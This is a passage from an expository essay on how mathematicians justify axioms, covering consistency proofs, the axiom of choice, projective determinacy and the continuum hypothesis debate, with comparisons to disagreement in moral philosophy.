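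Critics do not dispute the mathematics, but they doubt that it amounts to a proof of consistency. Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, extends the method to set theory, but also describes a trivial selector. It checks whether the given number codes a contradiction. If not, it writes out the calculation. If so, it uses the contradiction to prove that the number *doesn't* code one, since a contradiction proves anything. Heck (2019), in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, had already objected that a theory can prove a very weak kind of consistency about itself, which requires only a proof that each number is provably not a contradiction. Artemov replied that he had himself rejected this notion, but Heck did not accept the reply. Chow (2019), in *Forward*, thought that this kind of construction had long been known.

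Artemov rules out the do-nothing selector by also requiring an ordinary, informal proof of consistency from which the selector must be extracted. He points out that the argument from Gödel's theorem relies on informal judgement too, because Rosser's trick yields a different "consistency" statement that PA does prove, and logicians set it aside as unnatural. That is a fair reply, but his case then depends on the informal proof, which uses induction for formulas of every complexity, and a reader who doubts PA doubts exactly that kind of induction.

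Gadsby's *Properties of Selector Proofs* (2025) shows that a theory T can selector-prove that W is consistent exactly when T proves Con(T) → Con(W). If W is T itself, the condition is Con(T) → Con(T), which is trivially true. So the formal part of Artemov's proof offers no more assurance than a proof that PA is consistent relative to itself.

### Refuted axioms and withdrawn refutations

At least one other proposed axiom has failed since Frege's law. In the late 1960s, William Reinhardt proposed a large cardinal axiom according to which the whole universe of sets can be mapped into itself in a way that moves some sets but preserves every truth about them. In 1971, Kenneth Kunen derived a contradiction from it in ZFC. His proof used the axiom of choice, so it left open whether Reinhardt's axiom could be consistently added to set theory without choice.

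In September 2011 Edward Nelson, who rejected the usual induction principle, announced a proof that PA is inconsistent. Terence Tao found a mistake within days, and Nelson withdrew the claim. In *what if peano is inconsistent* (2011), a blog post of 1 October, the writer remembers wondering, about a talk on a similar "proof", which theory the speaker was using to prove the others inconsistent. A speaker with an actual derivation of 0 = 1 could answer that it doesn't matter, because anyone can check the derivation line by line. Consistency can't be checked this way, because however many derivations a mathematician examines without finding a contradiction, the next one could contain it.

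Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medallist who became a leading advocate of computer-checked proof, suggested in a 2010 lecture that Peano arithmetic might be inconsistent. He wanted mathematicians to look for ways to recognise reliable proofs even in an inconsistent system. Few mathematicians share his doubt, but it shows that someone can trust formal checking without being confident in the axioms.

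### Consistent but false

Suppose PA is consistent, and add to it the statement that PA is *inconsistent*. If this produced a contradiction, PA could prove Con(PA) by reductio, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out. So the enlarged theory is consistent. It is also false, because it implies that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA, and no number does. Grobner shows that the theory stays consistent even with the further axioms that 0 is not that number, 1 is not that number, and so on through all the natural numbers.

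Moral principles can be consistent and wrong in the same way. The rule that people ought to help everyone except those born on a Tuesday contains no contradiction, but it is a bad rule. An inconsistent view can also be partly right. Ash and Clarke-Doane quote three set theorists who remark that an extreme Platonist (someone who thinks that sets exist independently of us) would prefer an inconsistent theory that was partly faithful to the facts over a consistent but false one. Likewise, someone whose moral principles occasionally conflict may be closer to the truth than a consistent fanatic.

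Mathematicians can have good reasons to believe that their axioms are consistent without a proof. Some people overlook this when they conclude from Gödel that mathematics is as uncertain as ethics because neither subject can prove its starting points. Mathematicians have worked with ZFC for about a century without finding a contradiction, although one would be easy to confirm and would make its finder famous. Contradictions in some other axioms came to light much sooner. Russell reported the one in Frege's system nine years after Frege's first volume appeared, and Reinhardt's axiom lasted only a few years. When Lean's developers had AI attack their kernel, it found faults in the program, not in the axioms. This evidence for consistency is not conclusive, since the shortest contradiction might be too long for anyone to have found.

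Refuted axioms have also done less damage than one might expect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Theorem and Foundations for Arithmetic* explains that Frege's derivation of arithmetic doesn't need his fifth law, only the principle that two concepts have the same number when the things they apply to can be paired off. If ZFC turned out to be inconsistent, mathematicians could probably rebuild most everyday mathematics on weaker axioms.

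Moral disputes are seldom about consistency. John Arthur rejected Singer's principle because he thought it was false, not because he thought it contradicted itself, so a consistency proof would not have changed his mind. Gödel's theorems leave mathematicians with a small doubt about whether their axioms contradict each other, much smaller than the doubt moral philosophers have about whether their premises are true.

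Ash and Clarke-Doane have a better argument for giving the two subjects equal standing. They say that scientists nearly all agree about observations, but that mathematicians' intuitions about sets conflict, much as philosophers' do. For example, standard set theory rules out sets that contain themselves, but some mathematicians and computer scientists find such sets useful. This argument doesn't depend on Gödel. Two axioms can each be consistent with the rest of set theory and still contradict each other, in which case mathematicians can't use a consistency proof to decide which one to accept.

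## How does a new mathematical axiom come to be accepted?

When mathematicians can't choose between axioms on grounds of consistency, they need other reasons. The history of the *axiom of choice*, the C in ZFC, shows what those reasons are. According to this axiom, for any collection of non-empty sets there is a function that picks one member from each. Several leading mathematicians rejected it in 1905, but most mathematicians now use it without comment.

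The axiom of choice isn't needed for a finite collection of sets, or when a rule specifies which element to pick from each set. Russell's example was infinitely many pairs of shoes and infinitely many pairs of socks. The rule "take the left shoe" picks one shoe from every pair. But nothing distinguishes the two socks in a pair, so no such rule exists for socks, and only the axiom guarantees that there is a function that picks one sock from each pair.

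### Zermelo's proof and the five letters

In 1904 Zermelo used the axiom to prove that every set has a *well-ordering*, an arrangement in which every non-empty subset has a first member. The usual order of the natural numbers is a well-ordering. The usual order of the integers isn't, because there is no least negative number. Georg Cantor, who founded set theory, had called the principle a law of thought in 1883, but Maddy (1988), in *Believing the Axioms. I*, reports that by 1895 he had decided it needed a proof. For any set M, Zermelo's proof goes roughly like this:

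1. By the axiom of choice, there is a function f that picks a member from each non-empty subset of M.
2. Put f's pick from the whole of M first, its pick from the remaining members second, and so on. If anything remains after infinitely many picks, f picks from that too.
3. Any two orderings that follow this recipe agree as far as the shorter one goes, so all of them join into a single ordering.
4. That ordering includes every member of M. If it left some out, f would pick one of them to come next.

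The proof gives no rule for f. It establishes that the real numbers have a well-ordering without showing how to write one down.

Émile Borel objected that Zermelo had only shown that well-ordering M and choosing a member from each of its subsets are equivalent problems, and had solved neither. Jacques Hadamard disagreed, and in 1905 a French journal published five letters on the matter among Borel, Hadamard, René Baire and Henri Lebesgue. Baire went further than Borel and denied that mathematicians may treat all the subsets of an infinite set as already available. Lebesgue asked whether anyone can prove that an object exists without defining it, and thought not. Hadamard replied that whether a function exists is a separate question from whether anyone can describe it, and that the second question is more about human minds than about mathematics. He also saw nothing wrong with making infinitely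 many choices when none of them depends on the others.

The critics were arguing about a premise, and more fundamentally about what it takes for a mathematical object to exist. None of their main objections was to a faulty inference, and Borel even granted in his complaint that the theorem follows from the axiom.

### Zermelo's reply

Zermelo answered his critics in a 1908 paper that Maddy quotes at length. He asked how Giuseppe Peano, another critic, justified his own basic principles. Zermelo presumed that Peano had looked at the ways of reasoning mathematicians had come to accept, and pointed out that the principles behind them were evident and necessary for science. Zermelo thought the axiom of choice met both standards equally well. Cantor, Richard Dedekind and others had used it for years without stating it, which he thought only its self-evidence could explain. He also described seven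 theorems that he thought nobody could prove without it.

One of the seven is about *countable* sets, whose members can be listed as first, second and so on. If there are countably many sets and each is countable, then their members together form a countable set. The obvious proof takes a list for each set and merges the lists into one. But each set has many possible lists, and picking one for each of infinitely many sets requires the axiom of choice.

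Maddy, following the historian Gregory Moore, adds that Baire, Borel and Lebesgue had all used the axiom in their work without noticing. That was embarrassing for them, but it doesn't show that the axiom is true, since they could have given up the results that relied on it. The Paris mathematicians eventually worked out which versions of the axiom they could accept. They were the first to formulate *dependent choice*, which allows an infinite sequence of choices in which each may depend on the one before.

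Zermelo published his axioms for set theory in the same year. According to Maddy, his main aim was to secure the well-ordering proof by listing everything it assumed, and avoiding the paradoxes was secondary. He had wanted to prove the axioms consistent first, but MacTutor's *Ernst Friedrich Ferdinand Zermelo* records that he failed and published them anyway.

### Two balls from one

The axiom of choice also has consequences that look false. In 1924 Stefan Banach and Alfred Tarski used it to prove that a solid ball can be divided into finitely many pieces that can be rearranged, using only rotations and shifts, into two balls of the original size. Five pieces are enough, according to the book *The Axiom of Choice*.

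The proof starts from two rotations, a and b, about different axes, and their reverses, A and B. With suitable angles, a string of these letters always moves something unless its letters cancel out, as they do in aA. The proof uses the collection of all strings with any cancelling already done. Putting an a in front of each string that begins with A cancels the A and gives every string that doesn't begin with a. Adding the strings that begin with a completes the collection. The strings that begin with b or B give a second complete collection in the same way.

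The construction turns strings into pieces of a ball by choosing one starting point from each family of points that the rotations carry into one another. A string of rotations from the starting point then identifies each point in the family, though points on the axes need separate treatment. This step requires the axiom of choice because there are uncountably many families and no rule for choosing the starting points.

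Some of the pieces are so scattered that they have no volume, so the theorem doesn't contradict the principle that moving an object preserves its volume. Some mathematicians still took the theorem as a reason to reject the axiom, but most concluded that not every set of points has a volume.

Gödel dealt with the separate worry that the axiom of choice might lead to a contradiction. By 1938 he had described the *constructible* sets, which appear in stages, each containing only sets that can be defined from earlier ones. The definitions come in an order, so one can always pick the member of a set whose definition comes first, and the axiom of choice therefore holds among the constructible sets. The other axioms hold there too, so if they are consistent on their own, they remain consistent with choice added. The constructible sets also include all the ordinary natural numbers, so if ZFC proved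 a falsehood about those numbers, the other axioms would prove it without choice. In 1963 Paul Cohen showed that the other axioms, if consistent, cannot prove choice.

By then algebraists had accepted the axiom. In 1930 Bartel van der Waerden published an influential algebra textbook that relied on it. Dutch colleagues persuaded him to drop it from the second edition, in 1937, but other algebraists protested so strongly about the material lost with it that he restored it in 1950. The mathematician Eric Schechter thinks that most of his colleagues outside logic and set theory accept the axiom chiefly because it simplifies their work. Lean's three usual axioms include a form of it. Zermelo stated the axiom in a few lines, but mathematicians needed about forty years to judge it, so an axiom can be harder to judge than to propose, which reverses the usual generator–verifier gap.

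### Believing axioms because of their consequences

Russell had described this kind of reasoning, which he called the *regressive method*, in a 1907 passage that Heron quotes in *Set-theoretic justification and the theoretical virtues*. Russell thought that people often believe the premises of mathematics because they can see that the consequences are true. For example, hardly anyone relies on the axioms of set theory to believe that 2 + 2 = 4, but the axioms gain support because this and many other known truths follow from them, much as a law of physics gains support from observations.

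Judging an axiom by its consequences can go wrong, because false premises also have true consequences. Frege derived all of arithmetic from his fifth law before Russell derived a contradiction from it. Russell used the same method to defend his own axiom of reducibility, which few people liked and which was later abandoned. He needed it to recover ordinary mathematics from a system he had restricted to avoid paradoxes.

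The axiom of *replacement* reflected better on the method. According to this axiom, if a rule assigns an object to each member of a set, then those objects also form a set. Around 1922 Abraham Fraenkel and Thoralf Skolem noticed that Zermelo's axioms failed to guarantee a set that set theorists had taken for granted. Let N be the set of natural numbers, P(N) the set of all subsets of N, P(P(N)) the set of all subsets of P(N), and so on. Zermelo's axioms guarantee each set in this series but not a set that contains them all. Replacement guarantees that set too, because a rule can assign N to 0, P(N) to 1, and so on through the natural numbers.

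Maddy quotes the philosopher George Boolos, who argued for adopting replacement because it has "many desirable consequences and (apparently) no undesirable ones". For a long time, all the known desirable consequences were within set theory. In 1975 Donald Martin used replacement to prove a theorem about fairly simple sets of real numbers, the sort Borel and Lebesgue had studied, and Harvey Friedman's work showed that the axiom was essential to it.

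### Intrinsic and extrinsic reasons

In 1947 Gödel distinguished two kinds of reason for accepting a new axiom of set theory. *Intrinsic* reasons come from the concept of a set. *Extrinsic* reasons come from what the axiom achieves. For example, it might give much simpler proofs of results that mathematicians can already prove, or replace many proofs with one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Large Cardinals and Determinacy* (2013) quotes Gödel's view that a sufficiently fruitful axiom would deserve to be accepted at least in the way that physicists accept a well-established theory, even if nothing in the concept of a set required it.

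Most set theorists now have in mind the *iterative* concept of set, on which sets form in stages. Nothing exists before the first stage, and each stage adds every set whose members appeared earlier. The axiom of pairing, that any two things a and b form a set {a, b}, follows at once, because the pair appears right after the later of the two. Replacement doesn't follow so easily, because nothing in this picture guarantees enough stages.

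Maddy concludes that even ZFC doesn't rest on intrinsic reasons alone. She describes the axiom of infinity (that an infinite set exists) as a bold hypothesis of Cantor's that succeeded. She notes that textbooks defend it on the grounds that mathematicians can't develop the real numbers without it. In a 2011 book, she went further and suggested that intrinsic reasons matter only to the extent that they lead to extrinsic benefits.

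*On Forms of Justification in Set Theory* (Barton, Ternullo and Venturi, 2020) quotes two philosophers who object to accepting axioms for their success. Mary Tiles thinks it circular to support the foundations of mathematics with theorems that rest on them. But this would be circular only if people had no other grounds for believing the theorems, and they were sure of arithmetic long before anyone wrote down axioms for sets. William Tait's objection is harder to answer. He asks how anyone can know that an axiom adopted for its success won't contradict something the concept of a set requires. Nobody can know this in advance, so an axiom accepted this way is always open to correction.

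### An axiom about infinite games

*Projective determinacy* is the most impressive case of an axiom with extrinsic support. It concerns a game in which two players take turns naming natural numbers forever. They first fix a set A of infinite sequences of natural numbers (set theorists treat each such sequence as a real number). Player I wins if the sequence they produce belongs to A; otherwise player II wins. A is *determined* if one of the players has a winning strategy, a rule for choosing moves that wins whatever the other player does.

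If A is countable, its sequences can be listed, and player II can always win. On her first turn, she names a number that differs from the first sequence's number in that position, on her second turn she does the same with the second sequence, and so on. The resulting sequence differs from every sequence in A. The axiom of choice rules out the simplest assumption, that every set is determined, because it allows mathematicians to build a set by going through the strategies and making each one fail.

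Set theorists therefore apply the assumption only to sets with a reasonably explicit definition. The *projective* sets are the sets built from open sets (such as an interval without its endpoints) by repeatedly taking complements and projections. A projection is like the shadow that a shape in the plane casts on a line. Projective determinacy, or PD, is the axiom that every projective set is determined.

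PD answers questions that had been open for decades. One was whether every projective set is *Lebesgue measurable*, meaning that it has a well-behaved length, area or volume. In 1925 Nikolai Luzin predicted that nobody would ever know. He was right about the methods of his time, since Gödel's and Cohen's techniques later showed that ZFC cannot settle the question. PD implies that every projective set is measurable. It follows that at least one of the pieces in Banach and Tarski's theorem is not projective, and so lacks this kind of definition.

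Another question was whether a projective set can have a size between that of the natural numbers and that of the real numbers. Morton Davis proved in 1964 that determinacy rules this out. A variant of the game, played with sequences of 0s and 1s, shows why. On each turn, player I adds a finite string of digits of any length and player II adds a single digit. If player I has a winning strategy, different endless series of replies by player II lead to different members of A, so A is as large as the set of all real numbers. If player II has a winning strategy, A is countable.

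The main rivals to determinacy were the large cardinal axioms. In 1970 Martin proved that one of these, the existence of a *measurable cardinal*, implies determinacy for the first level of projective sets. In 1985 Martin and John Steel extended this to every level, using a stronger kind of large cardinal named after Hugh Woodin. If there are n Woodin cardinals with a measurable cardinal above them, all sets up to level n + 1 are determined, so infinitely many Woodin cardinals imply PD. Combined with Woodin's work, their result gave determinacy for an even wider class of sets.

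### Why many set theorists count this as evidence

Maddy (1988), in *Believing the Axioms. II*, quotes several of the strongest supporters of projective determinacy (PD) denying that it is self-evident. They argued instead that its consequences looked right, and one of those consequences came close to a successful prediction.

Each level of the projective sets has two sides, Σ and Π, and the complement of a set on one side is on the other. Set theorists wanted to know on which side a definable form of choice holds. It holds on a side if, for any set in the plane on that side, they can pick one point from each vertical line that meets the set and get a set of the same level and side. ZFC proves this for Π at level 1 and for Σ at level 2, but doesn't settle the higher levels. If every set were constructible, the property would stay on the Σ side at all higher levels. In a talk in 1967, John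 Addison discussed related properties that also alternate at first, and said that more people, Gödel among them, expected the alternation to continue. About a month later, set theorists showed that determinacy implies that those properties alternate at every level. In 1971 Yiannis Moschovakis proved the same for the definable form of choice.

Martin obtained a different kind of support while trying to refute determinacy. One infinite sequence ranks at least as high as another if a computer that can look up the first can calculate the second. Sequences of equal rank share a *Turing degree*, and a *cone* consists of all the degrees at or above a given one. Martin proved that if determinacy holds, then for any set of degrees (any projective set, in the case of PD), the set or its complement contains a cone. He was sure this was false and looked for a counterexample among the many sets of degrees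 he knew. For each one, ZFC alone was enough to prove the prediction.

Barton and colleagues count this as prediction and confirmation, like that in the natural sciences. But if PD is consistent with ZFC, ZFC can never refute any of its consequences, and the same is true of every rival axiom consistent with ZFC. Martin's search was therefore a severe test of PD's consistency but a much weaker test of its truth. Still, determinacy had drawn attention to cones, which almost nobody had studied before and which became useful in the theory of degrees.

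The agreement with large cardinal axioms is probably the strongest evidence for projective determinacy (PD). Determinacy came from the study of games and definable sets of real numbers, and large cardinals from the idea that the stages of set formation go on as far as possible. Yet Woodin cardinals imply PD, and axioms like PD imply that there are models of set theory containing comparable large cardinals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that when plausible statements from separate areas imply one another, each gains support from the other.

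Attractive consequences don't guarantee that an axiom is consistent. In 1979, Woodin derived PD from large cardinal axioms so strong that, by Kunen's result, most of them contradict the axiom of choice. There is now reason to think that they also contradict the remaining axioms of set theory. If so, set theorists obtained an attractive theory of the real numbers from a contradiction without realising it. Later proofs used weaker assumptions, so PD no longer depends on those axioms.

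### Is the distinction well defined?

Barton and colleagues doubt that intrinsic and extrinsic reasons are separate. On the intrinsic side, they count four concepts of a set, which favour different axioms. For example, if a set is any collection that isn't too big, replacement looks natural and the axiom that the subsets of any set form a set looks doubtful. The reverse is true on the iterative concept. Set theorists gave a full account of the iterative concept only around 1970, decades after they had adopted the axioms that textbooks now derive from it.

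Against extrinsic justification, they object that almost every proposed axiom is fruitful in some way. The axiom that every set is constructible settles many open questions, but it rules out measurable cardinals. Determinacy for *all* sets of real numbers makes every such set well behaved, but it contradicts the axiom of choice. They also cite experiments by Matthew Inglis and Andrew Aberdein in which mathematicians disagreed widely when rating the same proof for qualities such as usefulness.

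These complaints show that neither kind of reason settles every dispute, but not that the distinction between them is ill defined. Zermelo's reply to his critics better supports that conclusion, because he used the success of the axiom of choice as evidence that it was self-evident. Maddy treats this argument as mainly intrinsic, but it could equally be extrinsic. Arana (2024), in *Disagreement About New Axioms in Mathematics*, also concludes that the distinction is not well defined.

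Maddy conceded in 1988 that the line between justifying an axiom from the concept of a set and justifying it by its consequences is vague. The distinction is still useful because some axioms fall clearly on one side. The case for the axiom of pairing comes almost entirely from the concept of a set, while the early case for projective determinacy (PD) came almost entirely from its consequences.

Barton and colleagues would replace the distinction with the single question of whether an axiom helps give the best explanation of the theorems mathematicians already accept. Heron objects that nobody has said what it means for an axiom to *explain* a theorem rather than just imply it. He prefers to judge axioms directly by the qualities of a good scientific theory, such as simplicity, fertility and the power to unify separate results.

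### Is mathematical depth objective?

Maddy's 2011 book uses "depth" as a general term for what makes an axiom fruitful. She holds that depth is entirely objective, so the whole mathematical community could be wrong about which axioms are deep. Heron partly agrees, because whether an axiom unifies certain results is a mathematical fact that doesn't depend on what anyone wants. But if one axiom is simpler and another unifies more, choosing between them requires deciding how much weight to give simplicity and unity. No theorem of set theory settles that, so Heron concludes that people have to supply the weights. He adapts the argument from the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, who made a similar point about scientific theories.

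Heron considers whether Maddy meant only that the individual qualities are objective. He thinks this fits badly with her claim that the continuum hypothesis could have a definite truth value, fixed by the deepest axioms, even if nobody ever finds them. An axiom that did better than its rivals in every respect would win on any weighting, but the axiom of choice did not. Mathematicians had to weigh a large part of algebra against a very strange theorem about balls.

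Heron also thinks that scientists can adjust their weights when predictions fail, whereas set theorists get no such feedback. Martin's search for a counterexample resembles such feedback, but a counterexample would only have shown that determinacy was inconsistent with ZFC, not how to weigh simplicity against unity. So Heron seems right about close contests. His argument is much weaker where mathematicians share their priorities, as the algebraists who protested to van der Waerden largely did.

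### Five tests for an axiom

None of these arguments amounts to a procedure that can settle whether an axiom is true. Mathematicians relied on several partial tests, most of which people could also try on a moral principle:

1. The axiom fits the concept it describes. Pairing passes easily, replacement less so, and PD had almost no support of this kind at first.
2. It recovers results that mathematicians already accept. Choice did this for the theorem about countable sets, and replacement for the set containing N, P(N), P(P(N)) and so on.
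3. It is fruitful, in that it answers open questions or makes proofs simpler. Choice did this for algebra and PD for the projective sets.
4. Independent lines of research lead to it, as games and large cardinals both led to PD.
5. It is consistent if the axioms already in use are consistent. Gödel proved this for choice. Nobody can give such a proof for PD in ZFC, if ZFC is consistent, because PD has greater consistency strength. Its supporters rely instead on the consistency of Woodin cardinals.

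## What happens when mathematicians cannot agree on an axiom?

Projective determinacy implies that no projective set of real numbers has a size between that of the natural numbers and that of the real numbers, but it leaves open whether some other set of reals does. Georg Cantor thought that none did, and his conjecture, the *continuum hypothesis* (CH), is the best-known statement that ZFC can neither prove nor disprove. Some set theorists support an axiom that makes CH true, and others support an axiom that makes it false. A third group thinks that both axioms are correct, each about its own universe of sets. If the third group is right, mathematicians can sometimes end a dispute about premises without anyone having been wrong, and perhaps moral philosophers could do the same.

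### Why ZFC cannot settle the question

Set theorists write ℵ₀ for the size of the set of natural numbers, ℵ₁ for the next infinite size and ℵ₂ for the one after that. In 1873 Cantor proved that there are more than ℵ₀ real numbers. The continuum hypothesis (CH) is the claim that there are exactly ℵ₁. Hilbert put it first on his list of open problems in 1900.

In 1938 Gödel showed that ZFC, if consistent, cannot refute CH. He again used the constructible sets, which appear in stages. Every real number corresponds to a set of natural numbers, so it is enough to count those:

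1. A stage with only countably many stages before it contains only countably many sets, because there are only countably many definitions available.
2. Every constructible set of natural numbers appears at one of these early stages. (This is the hard part.)
3. There are ℵ₁ early stages.
4. So there are at most ℵ₁ constructible sets of natural numbers, and CH holds among the constructible sets.

In 1963 Cohen showed that ZFC, if consistent, cannot prove CH either. His method, *forcing*, adds new sets to a model of set theory. *Forcing axioms and the continuum problem* (Asperó and Schindler, 2025) illustrates it with an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. The construction starts with a model of ZFC containing only countably many sets. It then builds the sequence finitely many digits at a time to meet a series of requirements, such as having 10,001 zeros in a row somewhere. However the sequence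 begins, adding finitely many digits can meet any one requirement. There are only countably many requirements, so the construction can meet them all in turn. For each sequence already in the model, there is a requirement that the new sequence differ from it, so the finished sequence is not in the original model.

Cohen added ℵ₂ new sequences at once. He then had to check that the larger model still satisfied ZFC and that the original model's ℵ₂ was still ℵ₂ in the larger one. The larger model has too many real numbers for CH to be true.

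CH is therefore a different kind of problem from the Riemann hypothesis, which stayed open until November 2026 only because nobody had found the proof. If ZFC is consistent, nobody can prove or refute CH from its axioms. Gödel hoped that large cardinal axioms would help, but *More than a Decade in the Set-Theoretic Multiverse* (2025) recounts that Azriel Lévy and Robert Solovay showed in 1967 that those axioms don't settle CH.

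### Two axioms with opposite answers

The axiom that every set is constructible makes CH true, but most set theorists reject it because it rules out measurable cardinals. Hugh Woodin, a set theorist at Harvard, wants a universe that is as orderly as the constructible sets but has room for large cardinals. Scientific American's *Dispute over Infinity Divides Mathematicians* explains that this once looked hopeless because each new kind of large cardinal needed its own method of construction, and there is no end to the kinds. In work published in 2010, Woodin showed that a suitable universe with room for one kind, the supercompact cardinals, would also have room for all the stronger ones. Nobody has yet constructed this universe, which is called Ultimate-L. The proposed axiom *V = Ultimate-L*, which states that this universe contains every set, implies CH.

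*Martin's Maximum*, which Matthew Foreman, Menachem Magidor and Saharon Shelah introduced in the 1980s, makes CH false. Cohen's construction can meet countably many requirements by taking them in turn. According to Martin's Maximum, for a very wide class of such constructions, there is always an object that meets any ℵ₁ requirements. The failure of CH follows quickly:

1. Suppose there are only ℵ₁ infinite sequences of 0s and 1s.
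2. Being different from each of them amounts to ℵ₁ requirements.
3. By Martin's Maximum, some sequence of 0s and 1s meets them all.
4. That sequence differs from every sequence of 0s and 1s, including itself, which is impossible.

There are as many real numbers as such sequences, so there are more than ℵ₁ real numbers. A longer argument shows that there are exactly ℵ₂.

Supporters of both axioms rely mainly on extrinsic reasons, but they want different things from an axiom. Justin Moore, who works on forcing axioms such as Martin's Maximum, told the magazine that the choice depends on what an axiom does for mathematics. Mathematicians have used forcing axioms to solve problems in several other fields. Woodin granted that Martin's Maximum is useful there, but he thinks set theory is about understanding infinity, and he doesn't see how the axiom helps with that. Heron's worry about how to weigh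 one virtue of an axiom against another applies to this dispute.

Blue's *What is it to be a solution to Cantor's Continuum Problem?* discusses Lingamneni's objection to the axiom V = Ultimate-L. The axiom's main attraction is that it would answer almost every question about sets, and Lingamneni complains that by this standard any answer will do. Until the Riemann hypothesis is proved, number theorists have to fear that it is false, whereas supporters of Ultimate-L have nothing similar to fear about the Continuum Hypothesis (CH). Blue replies that mathematicians test truth by proof, not by comparing their results with something outside mathematics. That reply works well when everyone accepts the axioms, but a proof of CH from V = Ultimate-L would persuade only people who already accept V = Ultimate-L.

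### The state of the dispute in 2026

In recent years, the case for forcing axioms has strengthened more than the case for the alternatives. In 2021 Asperó and Schindler published a proof that a strengthened form of Martin's Maximum implies (\*), an axiom Woodin had proposed separately. Both axioms imply that there are ℵ₂ real numbers. Quanta Magazine's *How many numbers exist* (2021) presented the proof as progress towards settling how many real numbers there are. Agreement between separate lines of research was strong evidence for projective determinacy, but it is weaker evidence here because both axioms came out of the study of forcing. According to Mathematics Münster (2026), the International Congress of Mathematicians, the field's largest meeting, invited Asperó and Schindler to lecture on the continuum problem in July 2026.

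*Gödel's Program in Set Theory* (2024) still calls V = Ultimate-L a compelling candidate, but the programme behind it may be in trouble. Woodin's HOD Conjecture concerns the sets that are definable from ordinals, as are their members, their members' members and so on. It says that if there is an *extendible* cardinal, a very strong kind of large cardinal, then these sets come close to making up the whole universe. *The effects of forcing on exacting and ultraexacting cardinals* (2026) notes that the conjecture is closely connected with building orderly universes for supercompact cardinals, which Ultimate-L requires.

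The trouble comes from a new kind of large cardinal, called *exacting*. If one exists, some sets are not definable from ordinals in this way. If ZFC is consistent with an exacting cardinal *above* an extendible one, the HOD Conjecture is false. *Large cardinals beyond HOD* (2025) shows that an extendible cardinal above an exacting one does not have this consequence. IFLScience's *Oops newly discovered infinities might have broken the mathematical universe* quotes Joan Bagaria, one of the set theorists behind the new cardinals, as saying that many people had thought the conjecture was probably true "until now". Woodin, who supervised Bagaria's doctorate, said "I don't buy it at all" in an extract from Quanta Magazine's *Is Mathematics Mostly Chaos or Mostly Order?* (2025) on the blog (Roughly) Daily.

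### Many universes of sets

Joel David Hamkins, a set theorist and philosopher at Notre Dame, thinks CH needs no new axiom. On his *multiverse view*, which he set out in 2012, there are many concepts of set, each with its own universe, and all these universes are equally real. CH is true in some and false in others. Set theorists know in great detail how to build universes of both kinds, and Hamkins considers this knowledge the answer to Cantor's question. He compares the situation with that of geometry, where mathematicians first treated non-Euclidean geometries as curiosities useful for independence proofs, then gradually accepted them as geometries in their own right.

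Asperó and Schindler argue against the related view that there are no facts about sets beyond what ZFC proves. Someone who holds this view presumably still believes that statements of arithmetic are true or false. But some arithmetical theorems depend on infinite sets, and theorems about those sets depend on much larger ones. CH concerns sets quite low in this hierarchy, so Asperó and Schindler ask why anyone would accept the higher levels but deny that CH has an answer. Hamkins's supporters could reply that forcing never changes the truth of an arithmetical statement but can change the truth of CH, which gives them a principled reason to treat the two differently.

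In 2015 Hamkins predicted that set theorists will never accept an axiom that settles CH, because they have too much experience with universes in which the axiom fails. Freiling's axiom of symmetry, one of the proposals on Blue's list, shows how this might happen. Suppose that each real number x is assigned a countable set of real numbers, f(x). Two darts land at random on the number line, at x and y. Since f(x) is countable, y will almost certainly miss it, and x will almost certainly miss f(y) for the same reason. So it seems obvious that there are two numbers, neither of which belongs to the other's set, which is what Freiling's axiom states.

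If CH is true, however, the real numbers can be ordered so that only countably many come before any given one. Let f(x) contain x and everything before it. Then for any two numbers, the earlier one belongs to the later one's set. Freiling's axiom therefore refutes CH. Most set theorists were not persuaded. They knew about such orderings, so they distrusted the intuition about darts.

Hamkins thinks mathematicians might have adopted the continuum hypothesis as an axiom if their history had gone a little differently. This is the thesis of his talk *How the continuum hypothesis could have been a fundamental axiom*, scheduled for September 2026.

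### Interviews with 28 set theorists

Hamkins's prediction was about set theorists, so the philosopher Deborah Kant interviewed 28 of them between 2017 and 2019. She had invited 45, and she reports on the interviews in *The Multiverse View and Set-Theoretic Practice* (2025). All 28 held or had held permanent professorships, 15 of them in Europe and 11 in the United States. Kant estimates that they make up about 8% of the profession. After a long conversation with each about their research, she asked for their opinion on the search for axioms beyond ZFC.

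Kant classified 11 of the 28 interviewees as *absolutists*, who typically believe in a single universe of sets and want to find the correct new axioms for it. Many of them already accept large cardinals and projective determinacy, but they disagree about whether to add V = Ultimate-L or a forcing axiom. Another 11 were *pluralists*, who are content with ZFC and don't expect the community to adopt any more axioms. Two of these compared models of set theory to groups in algebra, where nobody is surprised that a statement is true of one group and false of another. Both camps described building models as a game, which absolutists meant as criticism and pluralists as praise. The remaining six interviewees fitted neither category.

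According to Hamkins, set theorists' work shows that they accept many universes, whatever they say. Kant finds that this describes the pluralists well. Absolutists also use forcing, but one explained that the models it produces are just objects inside the one real universe. Seven of the 11 absolutists explicitly rejected the multiverse view. Working with many models is therefore compatible with either philosophy.

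Kant concludes that Hamkins is probably right that the set theory community will not adopt an axiom that settles CH, but for a different reason. Hamkins expected set theorists in general to reject any such axiom because of their experience with the alternatives. Kant thinks that absolutists may well adopt one eventually, but that the community as a whole won't, because the pluralists will refuse it, as they would refuse any axiom beyond ZFC.

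The study shows that both outlooks are common among senior set theorists. It is too small to show that they are equally common, and Kant acknowledges that it leaves out the younger generation. The interviews also predate the 2021 proof and the discovery of exacting cardinals, and such results can change minds. Woodin once argued that CH is false, but Kant reports that he changed course when that line of research reached a dead end.

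Her conclusion also depends on what counts as acceptance by a whole community. Some mathematicians still reject the axiom of choice, although everyone calls it a standard axiom. A new axiom could likewise become standard if pluralists used it without believing it. In *The hidden use of new axioms*, Kant (2023) reports that 23 of the same 28 people use large cardinal axioms in their research. Only five don't, so at least six of the 11 pluralists do. Some set theorists first prove a result with a large cardinal axiom and then look for a proof without it.

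### Could rival moral principles both be true?

If the multiverse view is right, set theorists who disagree about CH need not be mistaken about anything. Jonas (2019) argues in *Mathematical and moral disagreement* that they are really disagreeing about which universes are more beautiful or more useful to study. A pluralist about sets can also judge axioms more easily, because any consistent axiom is true of some universe. The no-gap argument depends on how hard it is to tell whether a premise is true, and for these premises the only difficulty is telling whether they are consistent.

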